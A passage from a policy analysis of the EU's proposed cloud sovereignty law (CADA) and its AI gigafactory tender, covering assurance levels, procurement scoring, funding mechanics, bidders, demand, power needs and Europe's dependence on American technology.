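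The software that controls the chips is not exempt. Nvidia's chips need drivers and other programs that Nvidia writes and updates, and only Nvidia can read some of the code. At levels 2 and 3, a provider would need audits of the security-relevant parts of this software and a plan for replacing them if Washington restricted their use. At level 4, Nvidia's control over the software would probably disqualify the service. A ministry might therefore be able to store secret files in a level 4 cloud but not run a large AI model there. The Commission may not have intended this, and it could amend the annex or adopt a definition of control that is easier for auditors to apply.

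Warso and Irion want the assessment to include critical hardware and its supply chain, because hardware and software depend closely on each other. This would give governments a more accurate picture. But if the highest level also required European chips, no provider could offer a powerful AI cloud that met it. Providers could more easily meet a requirement to disclose where their chips come from and keep spare parts.

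### Extra points for European technology

CADA would also give European suppliers a small advantage in some tenders. When public bodies buy innovative cloud services or AI systems, they would have to award points for "Union added value". Bidders could earn them with European software, research in Europe or hardware designed or made in the EU. The Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120.

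Suppose an American bidder scores 90 of the 105 points for price and quality, and a European bidder scores 82. If the American company gets 4 points for its European research and the European one gets 13, the European bidder wins by 95 to 94. The research criterion would then have decided the contract, although under the proposal it must be "ancillary and not decisive". A losing bidder could well challenge the award in court on that ground.

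An American company can improve its score too. The criterion could in theory encourage global companies to expand their industrial presence in the EU, according to Inside Global Tech. That would bring jobs to Europe without giving Europeans control. When European hardware is unavailable, bidders can also earn credit for chips from countries that help secure Europe's supply, which might include Taiwan or the United States.

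Another article is titled "open source first", but it only requires governments to encourage public bodies to use open-source software, taking cost, security and functions into account. Public bodies would still be free to decide whether to share software they have developed. Warso and Irion want a rule that does put open source first. Open-source software would make it easier to change providers, since an authority could run the same program on another cloud.

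### Faster permits for any owner

To increase the supply of computing power, CADA would require every country where companies are building data centres to designate at least one acceleration zone. The government would complete most of the environmental and planning work for the whole zone in advance and issue a general permit. A company would need extra permits only for features specific to its building, and the authorities would have at most 12 months to decide on them. Under CADA, governments should prefer disused industrial land when choosing a zone, and consider the electricity grid and possible uses for waste heat.

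These zones are open to American companies. The proposal requires fair and non-discriminatory access to land and grid capacity, and it forbids companies to reserve them just to keep competitors out. But Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecom operators, fears that a few large companies will crowd out smaller projects because they can mobilise money and other resources faster. It wants the same help for projects outside the zones. Its members would benefit, since many run smaller data centres close to their networks, but the concern is sound because a hyperscaler is better placed than a small European provider to fill a site as soon as it becomes available.

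Faster permits could therefore increase computing power in Europe while American companies keep or enlarge their share of it. The assurance levels would tend to reduce that share, but only in the part of the market that has to use them.

### Too strict or too weak?

American companies and European campaigners have almost opposite objections to the proposal. FleishmanHillard's *Beyond the headlines* (2026) reports that an association of large American technology companies called it "progressive market shutdown". Euractiv described its provisions as "keen to keep Americans on side".

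The charge of discrimination is strongest at levels 3 and 4, where a provider can fail because of its owner even if its security is excellent. The Commission's defence relies on the World Trade Organization's agreement on public procurement, which allows restrictions necessary to protect public order. This is why the proposal ties the higher levels to public order and requires a risk assessment. The defence is plausible for police files or military systems, but less so for a town's library catalogue.

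Warso and Irion raise the opposite objection to this threshold. They estimate that about 70% of public-sector activities would stay at level 1, without any assessment of whether they need more protection. They also fear that level 1 will become a maximum. It is described as a minimum in the Commission's introduction to the proposal, but the article only requires these bodies to use level 1 services, so a cautious purchasing officer might not dare to ask for level 3. They conclude that the law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build European alternatives.

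A rough calculation supports them. Suppose public bodies buy a fifth of Europe's cloud services, and the 30% of their activities above level 1 account for 30% of that spending. Those activities would then make up 6% of the market, or about €3.7 billion a year at its 2024 size. If American companies had all of this business and lost it to European providers, the Europeans' market share would rise from 15% to 21%. The real gain would be smaller, because European providers already have some of these contracts and foreign companies can compete for others at level 2.

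The Commission hopes for a larger effect, because it expects private companies in regulated industries to copy the requirements that public bodies set. A bank might decide that a level 3 cloud is safer and easier to explain to its supervisor. If many banks did so, the market could change much more than calculated. The Commission also argues that most public services do not need the highest levels, and that making a library pay for them would be wasteful.

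Warso and Irion would drop the public-order threshold or at least define it broadly. This would give European clouds more customers but weaken the legal defence against the American complaint. A safer change would be to let any public body request a higher level after explaining why it needs one. Some trade risk would remain, but a court could examine the reason for each decision.

Lawyers also worry that 27 governments will reach different conclusions. One country could put a hospital system at level 2 while another puts the same kind of system at level 3, and a provider would then have to build two services or give up one market. Inside Global Tech adds that some authorities may put off moving to the cloud until the assessments are ready. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* describes the Commission's compromise, in which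 the whole EU shares common criteria but each country makes its own assessments with guidance from Brussels.

The Commission's power to correct national decisions should reduce the differences between them. But the Commission would also recognise foreign countries and settle disputes between national authorities, which makes it an obvious target for American pressure in a trade dispute. Warso and Irion would rather have an independent board of national authorities keep national decisions consistent, and they want public consultation before the Commission recognises a country. A board would be harder for the United States to pressure, though it would probably be slower.

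### What earlier attempts suggest

Europe has tried to define trustworthy clouds before. Germany and France launched Gaia-X in 2019 and 2020 to connect European providers through common rules. It soon admitted Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Chinese companies as members, and the French provider Scaleway left in 2021 in protest at their influence. Gaia-X produced standards and labels, but hardly anyone had to buy a service that carried them. CADA is more promising in this respect because it would legally require public bodies to use recognised services.

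The EU cloud certification scheme is a more worrying precedent. The EU's cybersecurity agency published a first draft in 2020. Later drafts would have required providers at the highest level to have their headquarters in the EU and be immune from foreign law. France supported this requirement, but Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and others objected. A 2024 draft dropped it, but the EU had still not adopted the scheme when the Commission proposed CADA. The same governments now have to agree on levels 3 and 4, which revive much of the old dispute. The Dutch may see it differently after their experience with the MATCH Act. CADA also relies on the unfinished scheme for its security certificates, with national schemes as a substitute until it is adopted.

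France went ahead with its own standard, SecNumCloud. Since 2022 it has barred any single company from outside the EU from holding more than 24% of a provider's capital or votes, and all such companies together from holding more than 39%. These limits are much easier to apply than CADA's broad test of control. They also produced a new kind of provider, such as S3NS, which belongs to the French defence company Thales and runs Google's cloud technology in France. S3NS obtained the qualification in December 2025. Its customers get a provider with European owners and staff, but they still need Google to develop the software. Under CADA's annex, joint ventures of this kind can qualify, presumably up to level 3. If they win most of the new contracts, Europe would have more control over daily operations but would depend on American software almost as much as before.

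### Where the law stands

Parliament and the Council must both approve CADA. Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (11 November 2026) reported that members of the European Parliament wanted CADA to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help European companies grow.

According to Cattan, the draft report by the two members in charge would require public authorities to justify choosing closed software and have the Commission help maintain widely used open-source programs. The draft would also make national risk assessments more consistent, strengthen the audits without putting European companies at a disadvantage, and bring the rules for private companies closer to those for public bodies. Its conditions on AI use, electricity and water would remain alongside the wider aim of building more data centres.

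The changes to software and risk assessments answer some of Warso and Irion's criticisms. It is unclear whether the final law will be stricter, because other members can still amend the draft.

The Council's position is less clear. It has prepared two sets of amendments under the Irish presidency, but neither is public yet. Cattan urges Parliament to stand together against what the Council seems to want, which suggests he expects governments to weaken the draft's conditions. Ireland has a strong interest in the outcome because Google and Microsoft have their European bases there, although the country that holds the presidency is supposed to act as a neutral broker. Lithuania takes over the presidency in January 2027.

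Parliament's committees and then the full Parliament still have to settle their position, and the governments must agree on theirs. Negotiators from both sides will then work out a common text with the Commission's help. These talks have no fixed end date. The first Chips Act took about 19 months from proposal to entry into force. At the same pace, CADA would enter into force in January 2028 and start to apply a year later, and some public bodies would not have to leave their present cloud until 2030.

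## Can public money fill the gap, and who will use the capacity?

CADA would take years to change what public bodies buy. The EU's AI gigafactories can start sooner because their legal basis, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026), has been in force since January 2026. On 30 July, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the EU and participating countries pool money for supercomputers, invited bids for up to seven sites. The EU and national governments would together contribute about €10 billion and hope to attract another €20 billion from private investors, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026). The Commission had originally wanted to invest €20 billion itself, according to *Sliby vs. realita* (Sedlák).

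### From AI factories to gigafactories

The EU already supports 19 smaller "AI factories". These supercomputing centres have AI chips and advisers, and help start-ups and small companies free of charge. Under the regulation, even the best of them are expected to develop mainly middle-range AI models. The most powerful is JUPITER in Germany, which EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) puts at around 24,000 H100-equivalents. A gigafactory must have at least three to four times as much computing power.

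The gigafactory tender calls for fewer than the 100,000 advanced chips per site that politicians usually cite. It specifies two sizes of site, each to be built in two stages, with capacity measured in H100-equivalents, although bidders are supposed to install the newest chips.

| | Medium site (four planned) | Large site (three planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size, first stage | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
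| Minimum size, second stage | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Power for computing, second stage | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| EU money committed now | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money possible from the next budget | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

An Nvidia B300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so a large site could meet the final minimum with 40,000 B300s, and a medium site could open with 10,000. Mistral's data centre near Paris, which gets no help from this programme, would already exceed the medium site's opening size if its 13,800 chips are all B300s.

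At their minimum sizes, the seven sites would have 220,000 H100-equivalents in the first stage and 600,000 in the second. The EU has roughly 1.4 million today, so the finished sites would add about 43%. But the Commission expects the gigafactories and AI factories together to more than double the EU's AI computing capacity, according to Quartz (2026). That is possible if investors do spend €30 billion, mostly on equipment. At about €51,000 for each B300 with its share of servers and network, the money would buy nearly 600,000 chips, or close to 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The Commission's claim therefore depends on companies building far more than the tender requires, and the EU would give them no extra money for going beyond the maximum amounts in the table.

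### A promise to buy computing time

The regulation allowed the EU to support gigafactories in two ways. It could pay part of the construction cost and own part of the equipment, or it could promise to buy computing time. EuroHPC chose the promise, which works like this:

1. EuroHPC ranks the bids and signs contracts with the winning consortia, which are groups of companies, investors and public bodies.
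2. Each consortium raises the money, buys the chips and opens the site within 18 months.
3. Once the site has passed a technical audit, the EU and the participating governments start paying for computing time at a price agreed in advance. They pay in instalments over five years.
4. If money from the next EU budget arrives, the consortium has up to 12 months to expand the site to its full size.

Taxpayers pay nothing if the site never opens. The consortium has to raise all the money for construction first, as a neocloud does, but it can show its bank the public contract, as Nebius does with its Microsoft contract. EuroHPC JU calls this making the public sector a "strategic anchor customer".

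The contract is small compared with the investment. The EU has committed €1 billion, which participating states must at least match. Of the €2 billion for seven sites, a medium site would get €200 million and a large one €400 million. EuroHPC thinks a gigafactory will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, so the contract would equal 4% to 5% of that for a medium site and 8% to 10% for a large one.

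A large site's €400 million comes to €80 million a year, starting only after the site opens. Another €4 billion of EU money depends on the unfinished 2028–2034 budget. If that money arrives and states match it, public money would cover about a third of the €30 billion.

Even the committed amounts are maximums. The EU may pay at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. If a consortium opens a large site at the minimum size, with 16,000 B300s that cost about €820 million including servers, the EU's share would be about €140 million rather than the full €200 million. To get the full amount, the consortium would have to spend almost €1.2 billion on equipment. This gives bidders a reason to start bigger than the minimum, but only if they expect enough customers.

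### How much of the time public bodies would get

Public bodies would receive computing time in proportion to what they pay, and the amount would depend on the price. In the earlier neocloud example, each B300 and its share of the equipment cost $60,000 and bring in about $158,000 over five years. The EU and the states would together pay 34% of the equipment cost, or $20,400 per chip, which buys 13% of the chip's working time at the market price.

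So public bodies would get about an eighth of each site, or a quarter if they negotiated the price down by half. EuroHPC expects a large discount, but it is also buying services on top of the bare chips, such as ready-made tools for developers and finished AI models for public administrations, and these normally cost more.

This eighth is the part of a gigafactory that Europeans can count on. The EU's time is open to users in member states and countries associated with EU research programmes. It is free for public bodies, some EU-funded industrial research and innovation projects by small and growing companies. A European developer that wants to train a very large model could have more trouble, because the tender only requires operators to make their best efforts to provide one undivided block of chips for such work.

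The consortium has to find customers for the other seven-eighths.

### Seven sites and one American data centre

The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 was Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's AI company built in Memphis. Epoch AI estimated that its computing equipment could draw 946 megawatts. All seven gigafactories at full size would together need at least 930 megawatts, so in some years the whole European programme would be about as large as this one American site is today. A single large gigafactory would be about a sixth the size of Colossus 2.

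This comparison is approximate, since bidders may build more. The tender's figure also includes cooling and other support systems, which makes the European sites look bigger. Seven medium-sized sites may be more useful than one giant campus to hospitals, manufacturers and small AI companies, though they would be less useful to anyone who wanted to compete with the largest American AI developers.

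Private European plans are also larger. Nebius's two big projects in Finland and France would each be well above the 150 megawatts a large gigafactory needs. The company also plans to invest more in 2027 alone than the total hoped for across all seven gigafactories, though it would spend most of that in the United States. The public programme is more distinctive for the conditions it attaches to its sites than for their size.

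### Who is bidding, and why it is taking so long

In 2025, 76 groups told the Commission they were interested in building a gigafactory. They didn't have to commit any money at that point. Far fewer have announced formal bids.

| Bid | Main partners | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Nordic-Baltic | Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton | Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden |
| Spanish | The state technology company SETT, Telefónica, ACS, Santander, Multiverse Computing and the Catalan government | Catalonia |
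| Portuguese | The state development bank, Banco Português de Fomento, leads the bid | Sines |
| Czech | České Radiokomunikace | Near Prague |

In mid-November, Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026) reported the northern bid, and Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026) lists the four countries involved. Under the rules, a bid that covers several countries still needs one main site with at least 75,000 H100-equivalents. The EU would divide its money among the sites in proportion to their chips, so a small site with a fifth of them would get a fifth of the payment. These rules make it harder to please four governments by giving each a modest data centre.

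The Spanish group was far behind schedule in September, according to Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports that Portugal has offered up to €200 million for computing time. That is the national share for the first stage of a large site, so Portugal seems to be aiming for one. Another bid, AION, comes from a French group. The German AI cloud company Polarise (2026) announced in August that it planned to join a consortium.

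In October, EuroHPC moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) said this was because EuroHPC had received no offers. Companies rarely submit large bids early, and the original deadline was still three weeks away, so the lack of offers was less worrying than it sounds. On 5 November, EuroHPC extended the deadline for medium sites again, to 4 February 2027, and kept 3 December for large ones. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that some governments needed more time to finish their budgets and commit the money.

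EAIF (2026), which speaks for European AI entrepreneurs, warned in March that the timetable would be hard for countries whose 2026 budgets were already settled. According to EuroHPC JU, a government that has made only a provisional commitment must confirm it six weeks before bids close, which is now 24 December for medium sites.

Novinky.cz's *Čekání na AI gigafactory se protáhne. Brusel posunul termín* (2026) reports that České Radiokomunikace still intends to bid. But Jan Kavalírek, who handles regulation for the company's gigafactory project, said another unexpected delay did not look very professional. He said Europe needed to invest heavily in AI infrastructure instead of waiting for more paperwork.

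EuroHPC had not announced any winners by early December. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) gave early 2027 as the planned selection date, and Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the date for the sites to start work. The large sites could still come close to that date. A medium-site consortium that signed its contract in summer 2027 and used the full 18 months would open its site around the end of 2028. The full-size sites are unlikely to open before 2029.

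### Is there enough European demand?

At today's price of $4 an hour, seven sites at their final minimum size would bring in about €6.4 billion a year if customers rented the chips 90% of the time. Public bodies would pay for an eighth, so the operators would need about €5.6 billion from other customers unless prices fell. That is about 60% of what all European cloud providers earned in their home market from all cloud services in 2024, which was about €9 billion.

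The first stage needs only about €2 billion a year from commercial customers, which looks much more achievable in a fast-growing market. Building in two stages could also let governments see who rents the first chips before they pay for more.

The best evidence of European demand comes from the Czech bid. České Radiokomunikace has signed agreements with Spain's Multiverse Computing and Germany's Polarise, which together want to take tens of megawatts, a substantial part of the 120-megawatt site. But Polarise is a cloud provider, so it would have to find users. Both companies are also involved in bids elsewhere and might need less Czech capacity if those bids won. The agreements show that European AI companies expect demand to grow, but they don't prove that manufacturers or hospitals are ready to pay for computing power.

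Bidders can prove demand with letters of intent or advance contracts, and the customers do not have to be European. The tender names hyperscalers as possible anchor customers. They could run their own services on the chips they rent, and these services "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". Microsoft, for example, could rent part of a gigafactory and offer it to customers on its own terms. The CLOUD Act would then apply to those customers' data much as it does in Microsoft's Frankfurt data centres.

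Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) objects that the companies with enough demand to make such large sites pay probably include the ones Europe is trying to depend on less. Data-centre landlords already often lease new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts pay back the investment faster, according to the Commission's own impact assessment for CADA. Open Future also questions whether European AI will need computing on this scale, as do other critics of the race for size. By building the sites first, the EU would encourage European developers to work in ways that need them.

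EAIF proposes a stricter rule that would reserve publicly funded capacity for European users and give priority to start-ups, small companies and researchers. Anyone else would need prior approval and have to show that their use served European interests.

The case for letting hyperscalers rent space in gigafactories is mostly financial. A consortium with a five-year contract from Microsoft, like a neocloud with such a contract, could borrow and build more than one that relied on start-ups, and it would have fewer idle chips. A hyperscaler shut out of a gigafactory would also probably rent space elsewhere in Europe, at a site that no European public body would oversee.

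The tender includes some protection against foreign customers taking over the capacity. The operator must screen the final users of the whole site, including those who come through a hyperscaler. A public body made up of the Commission and the paying governments must approve any access agreement with a non-EU organisation that could threaten European interests. Bidders with only a few large customers must also explain how and when they will bring in more European customers.

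This last safeguard could come too late for the first chips. A hyperscaler with a five-year contract would use them for most of their valuable life, so Europeans would get old chips or have to wait for the next generation. EuroHPC could prevent this by favouring bids that keep hyperscaler contracts short or give European customers the right to buy capacity back. Either condition would raise the cost of borrowing, but without one of them, the public contract could help build another data centre for Microsoft.

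### Power and grid connections

Seven gigafactories running at a combined 930 megawatts all year would use about 8 terawatt-hours of electricity, around 0.3% of what the EU consumes. Europe can generate that much. Delivering 150 megawatts to one place is harder because it may require new substations and high-voltage lines, which often take several years to plan and build. For several years from 2022, Ireland's grid operator accepted almost no new data centres around Dublin because the local network was full.

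This helps explain where the bidders want to build. Sines, on the Portuguese coast, has plenty of power, undersea data cables and a deep-water port, and the Nordic countries have cheap electricity and cool air.

Building in two stages could still make it hard to secure enough power. EuroHPC suggests 20 to 50 megawatts for the first stage of a large site, but the operator would have only 12 months to reach 150 megawatts once the new EU money arrived. A consortium can't count on getting a connection that size within a year, so it would have to reserve the power now, for an expansion the EU has not yet funded. CADA's acceleration zones might speed up later projects, but bidding will have closed long before they exist.

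The power requirement may also be higher than necessary. If each B300 needs 2 kilowatts, 40,000 of them would use 80 megawatts. The tender lets bidders ask for a lower requirement if they can justify it, and a consortium with efficient chips probably should, because a smaller connection is easier to get.

### Which dependence would a gigafactory reduce?

The clearest gain would be in ownership and day-to-day control. An EU-controlled company must lead each consortium, though American companies may join as partners because the tender is open to members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Qualified staff in the EU must run the machines. If the US government ordered an American cloud provider to cut off a European ministry, a gigafactory with spare chips could serve the ministry instead.

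Legal dependence would also fall, though not to zero. The operator must keep its own data in the EU and protect the site from foreign laws. But American export controls would still apply to the chips, and the location checks in the Chip Security Act might too. Any part of the site that a hyperscaler ran would have less protection.

Dependence on foreign supply would grow. The smallest version of the full programme needs 240,000 B300s, or the equivalent in other chips. At $40,000 each, they would cost $9.6 billion, about a quarter of what the EU told Washington it intended to spend on American AI chips. Quartz reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with three American companies, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, so that bidders can get chips. The regulation also lets EuroHPC negotiate framework contracts that every consortium can use to buy processors. Buying together might get Europeans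 chips sooner, but it would not help if the US government blocked their export.

A refusal would hurt the consortium first. It would have land, a building, a grid connection and debts, but public payments would not begin until the chips were running. Banks will probably account for that risk when they set interest rates on loans for a gigafactory.

The tender is meant to reduce technical dependence over time. Bidders should have a European-controlled set of cloud and AI software in use within four years of opening. A bidder that takes the full four years will have the software in use for only the last of the five years of first-stage payments. European-designed chips are optional, which is realistic because few European companies have any to sell.

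Financial dependence will vary from site to site, according to who rents the chips. A gigafactory that rents most of its chips to European companies and public bodies could survive a dispute with Washington better than Nebius could. If American hyperscalers rent most of them, its loans will depend on their contracts, as Nebius's do. The contracts each consortium signs before it borrows will probably matter more for European independence than the size of the site.
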